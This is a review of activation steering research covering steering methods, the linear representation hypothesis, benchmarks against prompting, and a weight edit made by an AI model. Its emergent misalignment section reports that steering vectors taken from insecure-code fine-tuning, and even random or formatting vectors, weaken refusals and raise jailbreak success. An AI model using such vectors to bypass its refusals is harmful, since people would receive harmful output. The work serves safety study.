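Suppose the goal is to make a model answer in French. At the start of the reply, the steered and unsteered predictions differ a lot, so Dyn steers strongly. After a few French words, the unsteered model would continue in French anyway, so the two predictions agree and the steering weakens. Hewitt's objective, by contrast, penalizes this divergence. Dyn needs no learned sensing vector, but it runs the model twice for every token, which roughly doubles the computation.

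### Writing a steering rule into the weights

A fixed vector is easy to make permanent by saving it as a bias. A rule that varies the vector's strength with context can also go into the weights, and an experiment from November 2026 turned out to contain such a rule. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics without gradient descent. When the small model reasons at length, it tends to repeat the same few lines endlessly. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it hit the 32,768-token limit 93% of the time and scored 7.9%. After Astra changed 0.016% of its weights, the score rose to 48.1%.

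Takehi and colleagues presented this as a sign that language models can "natively" read and write the weights of other networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objected that Astra had written Python programs for the task and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, went further and showed that the edit is a special case of context-dependent activation steering. (Two of them, Hsu and Belkin, had also developed CLAS.)

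Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, sets out the steps. Astra wrote four short pieces of sound reasoning and a looping version of each, and took the mean difference of the activations, scaled to length one. This is the loop direction u. It then turned to the vectors wⱼ that the neurons add to the residual stream, which are the columns of a weight matrix, and edited them in two layers:

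wⱼ → wⱼ − α(u·wⱼ)u

With α = 1, this projects u out of the column, so the neuron no longer pushes the model towards looping. With α = 6, a neuron that used to add 1 unit along u adds −5 units instead, so it pushes the model away from looping whenever it is active. Astra tried several versions on practice problems.

| Edit to the two layers | Accuracy on practice problems (%) |
|---|---|
| None | about 9 |
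| Random direction instead of u, all columns | 12.5 |
| Part along u removed from all columns (α = 1) | 33 |
| Part along u reversed in all columns (α = 2) | 43 |
| Part along u reversed and doubled in all columns (α = 3) | 48 |
| Part along u reversed and multiplied by five in 64 columns per layer (α = 6) | 55 |

Removing the direction helped a lot, pushing against it helped more, and a random direction made little difference. Astra settled on the last version, with the 64 columns in each layer that added most to the loop direction on looping text.

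To see that this is steering, suppose that n is the list of neuron values for one token and that sⱼ = −α(u·wⱼ) for the edited columns and 0 for the others. The change to the weight matrix is then usᵀ, and the edited layer's output differs from the original by

(s·n)·u

This is a fixed direction multiplied by a strength that depends linearly on the network's activations at that token, as in CLAS. Here the strength depends on the activity of the selected neurons, which are presumably less active in text that isn't looping, so the push would be weaker there.

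Once the edit is in this form, one can improve the strength and the direction separately. Wang and colleagues trained a sensing vector for the same direction and got better results than Astra's choice. Barry treated the choice of s as a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. It looks for the smallest s, measured by Σ|sⱼ|, such that

s·n ≤ −δ for tokens inside a loop, and |s·n| ≤ ε for tokens of productive reasoning

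The edit has to push looping tokens away from u by at least δ and move other tokens by at most ε. No s satisfies every such condition on real text, so the program allows violations but penalizes them. Solving it took about a minute per run, compared with about eight hours of trial and error for Astra. The resulting edit matched Astra's results while changing one-eighth as many weights.

Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real output did, but in Barry's version the difference was small. The model scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with Astra's direction and 47.8% with one from real output, but it followed instructions slightly better with the direction from real output.

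Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, arrived at a fixed vector by fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions, changing only the weights with the largest gradient, at most 139,750 of them. The gradient concentrated the edit on channels whose values barely change from one token to the next. If a channel's value is always close to k, changing its column by δ adds about the same vector, kδ, to the residual stream at every token. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as such an edit. So loops respond to a constant vector as well as to one that depends on the context.

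Which kind of edit did better depended on the token limit. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's did better, and the two together did better than either alone.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 at 32,768 tokens (%) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit | 48.1 | Takehi and colleagues |
| Astra's edit, repeated | 50.9 | Barry |
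| Astra's edit, repeated | 52.1 | Syed |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7 | Barry |
| Gradient edit at full strength | 45.6–45.7 | Syed |
| Astra's edit plus the gradient edit at half strength | 62.2 | Syed |

These gains are large mainly because the starting score is so low. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scores between 44% and 52% at the same token limit when its long reasoning mode is off, as it is by default. The edit mostly restores an ability that the loops had hidden. This also explains why the edit helped outside mathematics, raising the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 21% to 62.3%. On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the mathematics score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

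## Why does adding a vector work, and are concepts really directions?

Most of the methods described so far treat a concept as a direction. The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions that can be added and scaled. If this is true, an honesty vector works because it adds more of what the network already uses to represent honesty. If it is false, the vector may still work, but doubling its strength may not give more of the same effect, and adding two vectors may not combine their separate effects.

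### What the hypothesis claims

Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, split the hypothesis into two parts in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). The first is composition as addition: when several features are present, the network adds up their directions. (A feature is any property that the network represents.) The second is intensity as scaling: the stronger a feature is, or the more confident the model is that it is present, the longer the vector that the network adds. Together they give

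h = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + f_m·v_m

where h is the activation, vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and fᵢ is its intensity. If a text is probably about a Monday but the reference is ambiguous, the intensity for "Monday" should be lower than in a text that names the day. Olah allows that some features may simply be on or off.

The formula above describes how a network stores features, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe can read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation, where the formula holds, from linear accessibility, where a dot product can recover each fᵢ.

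For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers and stores three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is present, at intensity 1, the reading along the first direction is −0.5, but it should be 0 because the first feature is absent. Treating negative readings as zero would fix this as long as only one feature is present at a time, but that isn't a linear operation.

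Storing features as directions is useful because it lets a network represent more features than an activation has numbers. If at most k of m features are present at once, k·log(m/k) numbers are enough, up to a constant factor, provided the features can be read nonlinearly. So a concept could be a direction in the network's own computation and still be hard to read with a linear probe.

Reading and steering also correspond to different formal versions of the hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* defines one version for the vectors of output words and another for the representations of input sentences. It proves that the first is connected to probing and the second to steering. This fits the finding by Zou and colleagues that the direction that best predicted utility had little effect when they added it.

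*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that some features are directions, from a strong one, that all of them are. There is good evidence for the weak claim. Linear probes can pick out many concepts, and adding a direction often changes behaviour in the expected way, while a random direction of similar size barely does. But researchers mostly test concepts for which they can write contrasting examples, so their successes are little evidence about everything else a network represents. Even for these concepts, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect varied widely from one input to another.

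### Why the architecture guarantees so little

The additive residual stream may seem to make the hypothesis true by design. Hewitt's earlier note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why it doesn't. Suppose that someone adds v to the activation after layer 10. By layer 20, the activation has become

h'₂₀ = h₂₀ + v + (u'₁₁ − u₁₁) + … + (u'₂₀ − u₂₀)

where u₁₁ is the update that layer 11 would have added without steering, and u'₁₁ is the one it adds with steering. The vector v itself is still there, but every later update has changed as well. The feed-forward parts and the rescaling steps are nonlinear, so these changes needn't be proportional to v or point in a similar direction.

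Only at the very end does the arithmetic become simple. If someone adds a·v to the final activation after its last rescaling, the score of each token rises by exactly a·(v·w), where w is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. For two tokens A and B, the logarithm of the odds between them therefore changes by

a·v·(w_A − w_B)

If the two tokens started out equally likely and this comes to 2, A becomes e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as B. Most steering happens many layers earlier, where no such rule applies.

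In a note, Hewitt suggests that steering in the middle layers may work because each layer adds to a running total, which may make it easy for networks to learn, through gradient descent, functions that use added information in a straightforward way. This guess is plausible, but it would explain only a tendency, which could fail for any particular concept or steering strength.

### Days of the week lie on a circle

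Some features can't be fully represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations and grouped features whose directions were similar. When they rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, the days of the week formed a circle, and so did the months of the year.

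A circle suits questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday, because the count wraps around. On a straight line, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends. Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use the circles for this kind of arithmetic. When they moved an activation around the circle, the model's answer changed predictably.

Moving the same distance around a circle requires a different vector from each starting point. Suppose the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). The step from Monday to Wednesday is then (−1.22, 0.97), while the step from Thursday to Saturday is (0.68, −1.41), although both mean "two days later". A steering vector for "two days later" that works from Monday would therefore fail from Thursday. Adding it to Thursday gives (−2.12, 1.41), which is still closest to Thursday but two and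 a half times as far from the centre as any actual day.

The circle is a mild exception to the hypothesis, because it shows that not every feature is a single number along a single direction. But two directions are enough to describe the plane it lies in, and each day still has its own direction from the centre, so a linear probe can tell the days apart.

### One vector for four tasks

In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments that conflict with both parts of Olah's account. He trained the vectors in both experiments with his KL-penalised likelihood objective.

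In the first experiment, he trained a single direction v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards one task, α₂v towards a second, and so on, each time without producing the other three. One task is to reply to prompts, such as a request for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop, with text that a language model classifies as negative. He chose negative sentiment because the model's ordinary replies tend to be slightly positive.

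Here, changing the vector's strength changes which task the model performs. If raising the strength only scaled the effect, a vector that makes a reply negative at one strength should make it more negative at a higher one.

A feed-forward layer can behave like this with very few parts. Let r be the reading along some direction, and let relu(x) be x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, which is a simple model of what a neuron computes. Three such neurons can produce

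relu(r − 1) − 2·relu(r − 2) + relu(r − 3)

This equals 1 when r is 2, and 0 when r is 1, 3 or 4, so the output responds only to a medium reading. Other neurons could respond to other ranges, giving each range its own effect. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, and gradient descent can search for a direction that happens to cross several such ranges.

In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors, v₁ and v₂, that each steered the model well for its own task. When he added them, the model did neither task and did an unrelated third one instead. If adding vectors combined their effects, the model should have done a combination of the first two tasks.

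One objection is that Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave strangely, so they may not correspond to anything the network represents when it reads ordinary text. A mean difference or a sparse autoencoder's feature at least comes from activations the network produced.

Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, because an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is an odd object too, and trained vectors steer better. He invites anyone who relies on the distinction to define "natural" formally and show that the definition excludes his examples, which he accepts may be possible.

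His reply is convincing about steering. After a vector is added, the network has to process the resulting activation even if no text would have produced it, and these experiments show that its response can be very far from linear. The reply is less convincing about how networks represent concepts on their own, because the hypothesis was meant to describe activations that come from text. One test of whether a vector is natural in this sense would be whether ordinary text ever produces readings along v as high as the four strengths.

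Hewitt cites some evidence of nonlinear representations that nobody designed. Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks (an older design that processes a sequence step by step) to repeat sequences, and the networks learned to represent positions in nested layers, like an onion, instead of as separate directions. This avoids the objection about naturalness, but those networks are quite different from large language models, so Hewitt wanted examples closer to ordinary steering.

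None of this rules out the weak claim. Hewitt himself says that some directions may be truly linear, but he rejects relying on linearity when safety depends on it. In practice, a test of an honesty vector at strength 1 isn't evidence about strength 3, and separate tests of an honesty vector and a caution vector aren't evidence about using both. Hoppe and colleagues ran into this problem with combining vectors when they steered several personality traits at once.

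### Many vectors for one behaviour

Hewitt showed that one direction can produce several behaviours. Several directions can also produce the same behaviour, so a vector's success doesn't show that it is *the* direction for a concept.

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) shows that a model's behaviour can't determine a unique steering vector at a given layer, even for someone with full access to the model. If v produces a behaviour and the later layers hardly respond to some other vector u, then v + u produces the behaviour too. Many such vectors u exist because activations have so many dimensions. In experiments on several models and traits, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that changes at right angles to the original vector worked almost as well.

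*The result of averaging the first 20 generated orthogonal vectors*, a 2024 LessWrong discussion, covers a more extreme example, a set of more than 800 vectors, all at right angles to one another, that each make a model write code. They can't all be close to a single "true" coding direction. If 800 vectors of length one are at right angles, the squares of their components along any one direction add up to at most 1, so a typical vector has at most about 3.5% of its length along that direction.

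The vectors could still work because of a small part they share, if they are long enough. Averaging them should then make that part more prominent, because the parts at right angles shrink relative to it. The post reports that a scaled-up average steered the model towards code. Averages for some other behaviours gave mixed results, and one sometimes produced science and mathematics problems and sometimes something else entirely.

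*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) tests statistically whether a steering vector for a concept encodes that concept. If it does, breaking the vector down into a sparse autoencoder's features should turn up the feature for the same concept. Shukla tried this for 950 concepts, with four ways of making the vectors and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The right feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance for any combination of method and layer. This could be due to the autoencoder's feature descriptions as much as to the steering vectors.

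### What attention does with a steering vector

If quite different vectors can produce the same behaviour, they may act through the same parts of the network. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced the effect of a steering vector through the layers after the one where they added it. They tested refusal, which is unusually easy to steer, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

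Much of their analysis concerns attention heads, which do two jobs. A head first decides where to look. It computes a query from the current token and a key from each token up to that point, and turns the dot products of the query and the keys into shares of attention that add up to 1. Researchers call this the QK circuit. The head then decides what to copy, by multiplying each token's activation by a fixed matrix W and adding up the results in proportion to their shares. This is the OV circuit, for "output" and "value". If Aⱼ is the share for token j, the head's output is

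Σ Aⱼ·W·hⱼ

Now add a steering vector s to every token at strength a. If the shares stay the same, the output becomes

Σ Aⱼ·W·(hⱼ + a·s) = Σ Aⱼ·W·hⱼ + a·W·s

The shares add up to 1, so they drop out of the last term, and the head adds the same extra vector, W·s, to the residual stream wherever it attends. The rescaling before each attention step changes the length of this vector but not its direction. So steering could in principle work without changing where any head attends.

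Cheng and colleagues tested this. For every new token, they ran the model without steering and saved all the attention shares, then ran it with steering but using the saved shares. They did the same for the copied content, and also tried removing only the part that comes directly from the steering vector. The table gives the average loss of steering effect across three models and two sets of prompts.

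| Change made during steering | Loss of effect (%) |
|---|---|
| Attention shares held at their unsteered values (QK) | 8.83 |
| Copied content held at its unsteered values (OV) | 64.00 |
| Only the vector's direct part removed from the copied content | 47.00 |
| Only the vector's direct part removed from the feed-forward input | 45.17 |

Holding the attention shares fixed reduced the steering effect by between 3% and 15% in each test, so steering hardly depended on changes in attention. The direct part, W·s, accounts for nearly three-quarters of the reduction from holding the copied content fixed. The percentages add up to more than 100 because the effects overlap. What a head copies in one layer becomes input to the feed-forward part of the next.

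The vectors W·s can also help interpret a steering vector whose meaning isn't obvious. Cheng and colleagues multiplied them by the unembedding matrix to see which words scored highest. When they tested one trained Gemma vector directly, the top results were only fragments such as "httphttps". After the vector had passed through the matrices of particular heads, the top words included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "never". These are selected examples, but they suggest that a direction that looks meaningless at one layer can become meaningful once later layers have transformed it. One Gemma head worked against the steering by suppressing harm-related words, which cancelled part of the vector's effect.

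To find out how much of the network contributes to steering, Cheng and colleagues divided each model into thousands of connections between components and estimated how much of the steering effect each one carries. About 10% of the connections were enough to recover 85% of the effect when the rest were held at their unsteered values. Random sets with twice as many connections recovered less than 10%.

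They then compared three refusal vectors in Gemma and Llama: a mean difference, one trained to make example replies more probable, and one trained on preferences. The vectors were between about 65 and 84 degrees apart, yet their important connections overlapped by about 90% or more, and the connections found for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others. At least for refusal, the vectors are more alike in the connections they act through than in their directions.

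Most of a vector's entries also turned out to be unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues ranked the entries by how much a small change in each would affect the output, then set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. The vectors kept most of their effect until about 85% of the entries were zeroed in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. Dropping the smallest entries worked up to about 80%, and even dropping entries at random worked up to about 40%, so the vectors are highly redundant. The three kinds of vector shared more of their remaining entries than expected by chance. This is another reason not to read too much into a vector's exact direction, since two vectors that differ in most of their entries can work equally well.

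These results come from one behaviour and one steering layer per model. Cheng and colleagues also studied the feed-forward parts much less closely, although removing the vector's direct effect there weakened steering almost as much as removing it from the copied content. Refusal may be easier than other behaviours to steer without changing the attention shares, because much the same change is useful at every token. Those shares might need to change for a behaviour that depends on attending to a different part of the prompt, such as following the second of two instructions instead of the first.

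## How reliable is steering, and when is prompting or fine-tuning better?

Refusal is unusually easy to steer, so success there is weak evidence about steering in general. Results for other behaviours conflict, partly because researchers test their vectors differently. A vector can look impressive in a few chosen examples and still ruin the text, fail on many inputs, or do no better than adding a sentence to the prompt.

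### What a fair test needs

A test has to measure the intended effect together with the quality of the text, since a strong enough push can always trade one for the other. In AxBench, the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, a language model rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the target concept (C), how well it follows the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

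3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

A reply's AxBench score is 0 if any of its ratings is 0. For example, a fluent reply that is full of the concept but ignores the user's question gets 2 for concept, 0 for instruction-following and 2 for fluency. It scores 0 even though the arithmetic mean of its ratings is 1.33.

The result also depends on the steering strength. Wu and colleagues found that raising it always lowered the instruction rating, whichever method they used. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept rating rose at first and then fell too. Comparing two methods at one arbitrary strength can therefore be misleading. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) compared methods at equal coherence instead. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards bad traits such as sycophancy. Prompting got a trait score of 71.6. A mean-difference vector got 74.8 when they accepted a coherence of 80 out of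 100, but 34.8 when they required its replies to be as coherent as the prompted ones.

Researchers also need to choose the steering strength on different inputs from those used to report results. Wu and colleagues chose it on five instructions per concept and measured the effect on five others. A test needs a control too, usually a random vector of equal length. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a stricter control by randomly splitting the training examples into two groups and subtracting one group's average from the other's. This control comes from the same texts but has nothing to do with the concept.

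Finally, the test should include prompting, because it is the obvious alternative and takes almost no work.

Most of these scores come from language models acting as judges. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) checked its judge against 23 people, who rated 296 replies. They ranked the five methods in the same order as the judge but were more lenient about fluency.

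### Vectors that work on average but not on every input

Early studies mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs. They made mean-difference vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, opinions and attitudes to risk, and tested them on Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they computed

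m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer

at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line measures how steerable that question is. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. The average slope can hide this. If half the questions have a slope of 3 and the other half −1, the average is 1 and the vector seems to work.

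Part of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was labelled A, others when it was labelled B, and many were better at producing "Yes" than "No". Tan and colleagues had already balanced the labels in the training examples, so balancing the data doesn't solve this problem. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

They also tested the vectors with new instructions in the prompt, some encouraging the behaviour and some discouraging it. Vectors that had worked without these instructions usually still worked, but less well on average. The vectors carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is a drawback for anyone using steering to get behaviour that a model doesn't normally show.

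Braun and colleagues studied what makes a behaviour steerable, using 36 of these datasets and Llama 2 7B. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none was clearly better than the rest.

Steering tended to work better when the activation differences from the individual training pairs pointed in similar directions. Suppose two pairs give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The differences (1, 4) and (1, −4) average to (1, 0), which points the same way as (4, 0), but each has a similarity of only 0.24 with it. In datasets where the differences agreed less, as in the second example, vectors had smaller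 effects and pushed the model's answers the wrong way on more questions.

A related predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector, meaning the distance between their averages relative to the spread within each group. The distance alone isn't enough to predict how well steering works. *What Can We Actually Steer?*, a 2025 study of 50 behaviours, found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and steering success.

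Braun and colleagues found that vectors made from 5 to 30 random examples differed widely from one another, whereas those made from 200 to 500 were nearly identical. Zou and colleagues usually used fewer than 200 pairs, so some of their vectors might have been different with other examples.

But a stable vector can still represent the wrong thing. Xenos and colleagues built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. They made each concept's vector by subtracting the average over all concepts from the average for that concept. The resulting vectors pointed mostly towards the topic, with a cosine similarity of 0.849, and their AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. More examples from the same skewed source wouldn't have helped, but removing the topic direction brought the score back up to 0.583.

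Researchers can check agreement and separation before they steer, but they need the training pairs first. Predicting from a description alone whether a behaviour can be steered remains "a long-term aspiration", according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026).

### AxBench

Wu and colleagues designed AxBench to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning. The model has to work a given concept, such as "terms related to apple trees", into free-form answers to everyday instructions. They tested two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each of these four settings, they took 500 concepts from descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features. Each concept has 72 replies that include it, written by GPT-4o-mini, and 72 ordinary replies as negative examples. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each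 concept.

| Method | Average score (0–2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (light fine-tuning that edits activations) | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model and 20 concepts only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA (low-rank adapters) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 |
| LAT | 0.127 |
| Probe | 0.098 |

Prompting scored nearly four times as high as steering with the mean difference, and LAT, Zou and colleagues' procedure, did worse than a sparse autoencoder. The probe's direction was almost useless for steering, even though it distinguished texts with the concept from texts without it about as well as the mean difference did (AUROC 0.940 versus 0.942).

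Some of the low scores reflect how the researchers trained or chose the vectors. A simple vector trained to make the example replies more probable scored 0.024 on the larger model at layer 20. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.788 for the same kind of vector trained with a different procedure, which included varying the steering strength during training. The vector scored 0.892 when they trained it with their own preference-based objective.

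Labels were a large part of the problem with sparse autoencoders. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the tags people put on their Stack Exchange posts, instead of to descriptions written by a language model. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature. On several forums, steering then scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study. Prompting also improved, probably because the new labels were simpler, and still scored higher than steering.

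Prompting has an advantage on this benchmark because developers train chat models to follow instructions, and "mention apple trees" is an easy instruction to write. The original ranking is therefore good evidence of how well each method adds topics to text, but weaker evidence of how well it produces traits that are hard to describe.

### Newer methods

By 2026, some steering methods had caught up with prompting on AxBench. The table shows scores for concepts from layer 20 of each model.

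| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One vector trained on preferences | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (a second network writes the vector) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Fixed vectors at all layers, trained to imitate prompting | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| The same with a strength that varies by token (A-PSR) | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The last two rows come from Heyman and Vandeputte. They ran the model on the same reply with and without a steering prompt, subtracted the activations, and trained vectors to reproduce the difference. Prompting changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, unlike a vector added at constant strength. On the smaller model, the higher score came with noticeably less relevant answers. A-PSR also narrowly beat prompting on personality traits in two Llama models, and beat it by 83.9 to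 71.6 in Qwen2.5-7B. Prompting was usually still better for formatting instructions, some of which include a number, such as how many sections to write.

Larger models are a harder test for steering because they follow prompts better. On Gemma-3-27B, Wu, Yu and colleagues measured 1.547 for prompting and 1.269 for their best vector. (They used fewer concepts and longer replies there, so these scores aren't comparable with those in the table.)

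Xenos and colleagues tested topics and other kinds of concepts. Their method, CCS, starts from a difference of averages and removes the parts along which other concepts vary at least as much as the target concept. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Truthful × informative (%) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.17 | 79.5 | 60.7 | 23.2 |
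| Short instruction | 1.03 | 71.9 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Mean difference | 0.48 | 84.8 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 92.2 | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Prompting did better than CCS on AxBench but worse on the other three tests, in this model and in two others. But the comparison favours steering, because Xenos and colleagues tuned CCS separately for each concept, whereas the prompt was one short instruction. That instruction made Gemma's answers less truthful than they were with no prompt, so a better one would probably have narrowed the gap.

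The broadest comparison so far, published by Yang and colleagues in October 2026, is less favourable to steering. They tested 23 methods, including A-PSR, HyperSteer, prompting and fine-tuning, and measured how strongly each brought out the target concept and how it affected fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also having worse side effects overall. On the larger model, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on the normalised side-effect measures.

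This is consistent with Heyman and Vandeputte's result, because A-PSR can win on AxBench, which measures only relevance and fluency, and still lose once mathematics and refusals count too. Yang and colleagues also used the two Gemma 2 models, which are small and date from 2024, so their results may not hold for the strongest current models.

### Emergent misalignment

Some side effects are more serious than clumsy text. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a steering vector can have the same effect.

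They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 coding requests. At each layer, they averaged the difference:

v = average of (activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model)

They added this vector, multiplied by three, to the original model at layers 22 to 25 while it read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. They tested this on two collections of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and counted the replies that were both harmful and coherent.

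The unmodified model gave no such replies, but the steered model gave them in all 16 categories of request, from disinformation to malware, even though the vector came only from requests for code. Vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports had similar effects. For the insecure-code data, the table shows the percentage of replies on StrongREJECT that were harmful and coherent.

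| Model | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00 | 11.50 | 18.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32 | 13.42 | 19.81 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00 | 19.81 | 23.32 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.60 | 21.73 | 57.51 |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.88 | 1.92 | 11.18 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.24 | 0.64 | 20.45 |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in every model, and the same was true on HEx-PHI. The steered models' harmful replies also contained less stray code, which would make those replies easier to use.

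Cao and colleagues conclude that steering can be riskier than fine-tuning, but they compared an amplified vector with ordinary fine-tuning, and an equally amplified change to the weights might have done as much harm. When they varied the steering strength on Qwen3.5-27B, a strength of 1, which adds the average shift without amplifying it, produced harmful replies to only 0.32% of requests. The rate peaked at 37.38% at strength 2.5 and fell to zero at strength 5, where only 4 of 313 replies were still coherent. At strength 3, the rate was 12.78% in this test and 23.32% in the main one, so the exact figures depend on the set-up.

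Cao and colleagues tested only harmful requests, so their main result is that the vector weakened refusals across many subjects. Models with emergent misalignment may still refuse harmful requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions, which the test didn't include. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect, so the harm came from what the vector encoded and not from steering itself.

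That is only partly reassuring, because harmless-looking vectors can also weaken refusals. Cao and colleagues cite Xiong and colleagues (2026), who found that vectors used to make a model keep to a data format also made jailbreaks more successful. They also cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that even random vectors could make models comply with harmful requests more often. Anyone who deploys a steered model needs to repeat the model's safety tests with the vector switched on.

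### Lost ability and clashing vectors

Researchers usually find that steering gradually reduces a model's ordinary abilities. Yang and colleagues measured the loss as the unsteered score minus the steered score, and found that it generally grew with the intended effect. They also steered in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with vectors made from English examples. The concept often came through as well as it did in English, but the replies became less relevant and less fluent, which a test of the concept alone would have missed.

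Losses also depend heavily on the method. Heyman and Vandeputte steered Gemma-2-9B to follow formatting instructions. Its coherence fell from 96.6 without steering to 82.3 with one version of A-PSR, but only to 95.1 with another. The model followed the instructions about equally often with both versions.

Adding several vectors creates further problems. If v₁ and v₂ have length one and someone adds both, at strengths a and b, the reading along v₁ rises by

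a + b·(v₁·v₂)

Suppose the dot product is 0.5 and both strengths are 4. Each reading rises by 6 instead of 4, so both properties get a stronger push than intended. If the dot product is −0.5, each rises by only 2.

Projecting v₁ out of v₂ before adding v₂ removes the overlap, but this corrects only the readings at the steered layer. Later layers may still respond to the two vectors jointly. Xenos and colleagues cite two 2026 studies, by Bhandari and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, which found that making directions perpendicular does not guarantee independent behaviours. In an extreme case, Hewitt's two vectors together produced a third task.

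### Where steering has an advantage

Steering can be useful without beating prompting everywhere. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues that researchers should treat it as another way of adapting a model, alongside prompting and fine-tuning, because its changes are local and reversible. Steering also takes little compute. A vector takes up no space in the prompt, as Tan and colleagues point out, whereas the model has to process a long instruction with every request.

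How steering compares with fine-tuning depends on how much data there is. Steering with mean differences does worse than fine-tuning on AxBench, but with only ten example replies, the context-dependent steering of Hsu and colleagues matched or beat both ReFT and LoRA. Neither study gave fine-tuning the thousands of examples a developer might have, so neither tests whether steering would do as well in that case.

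Yang and colleagues still consider steering useful because users who accept its side effects can increase its strength to get a larger effect than prompting produces.

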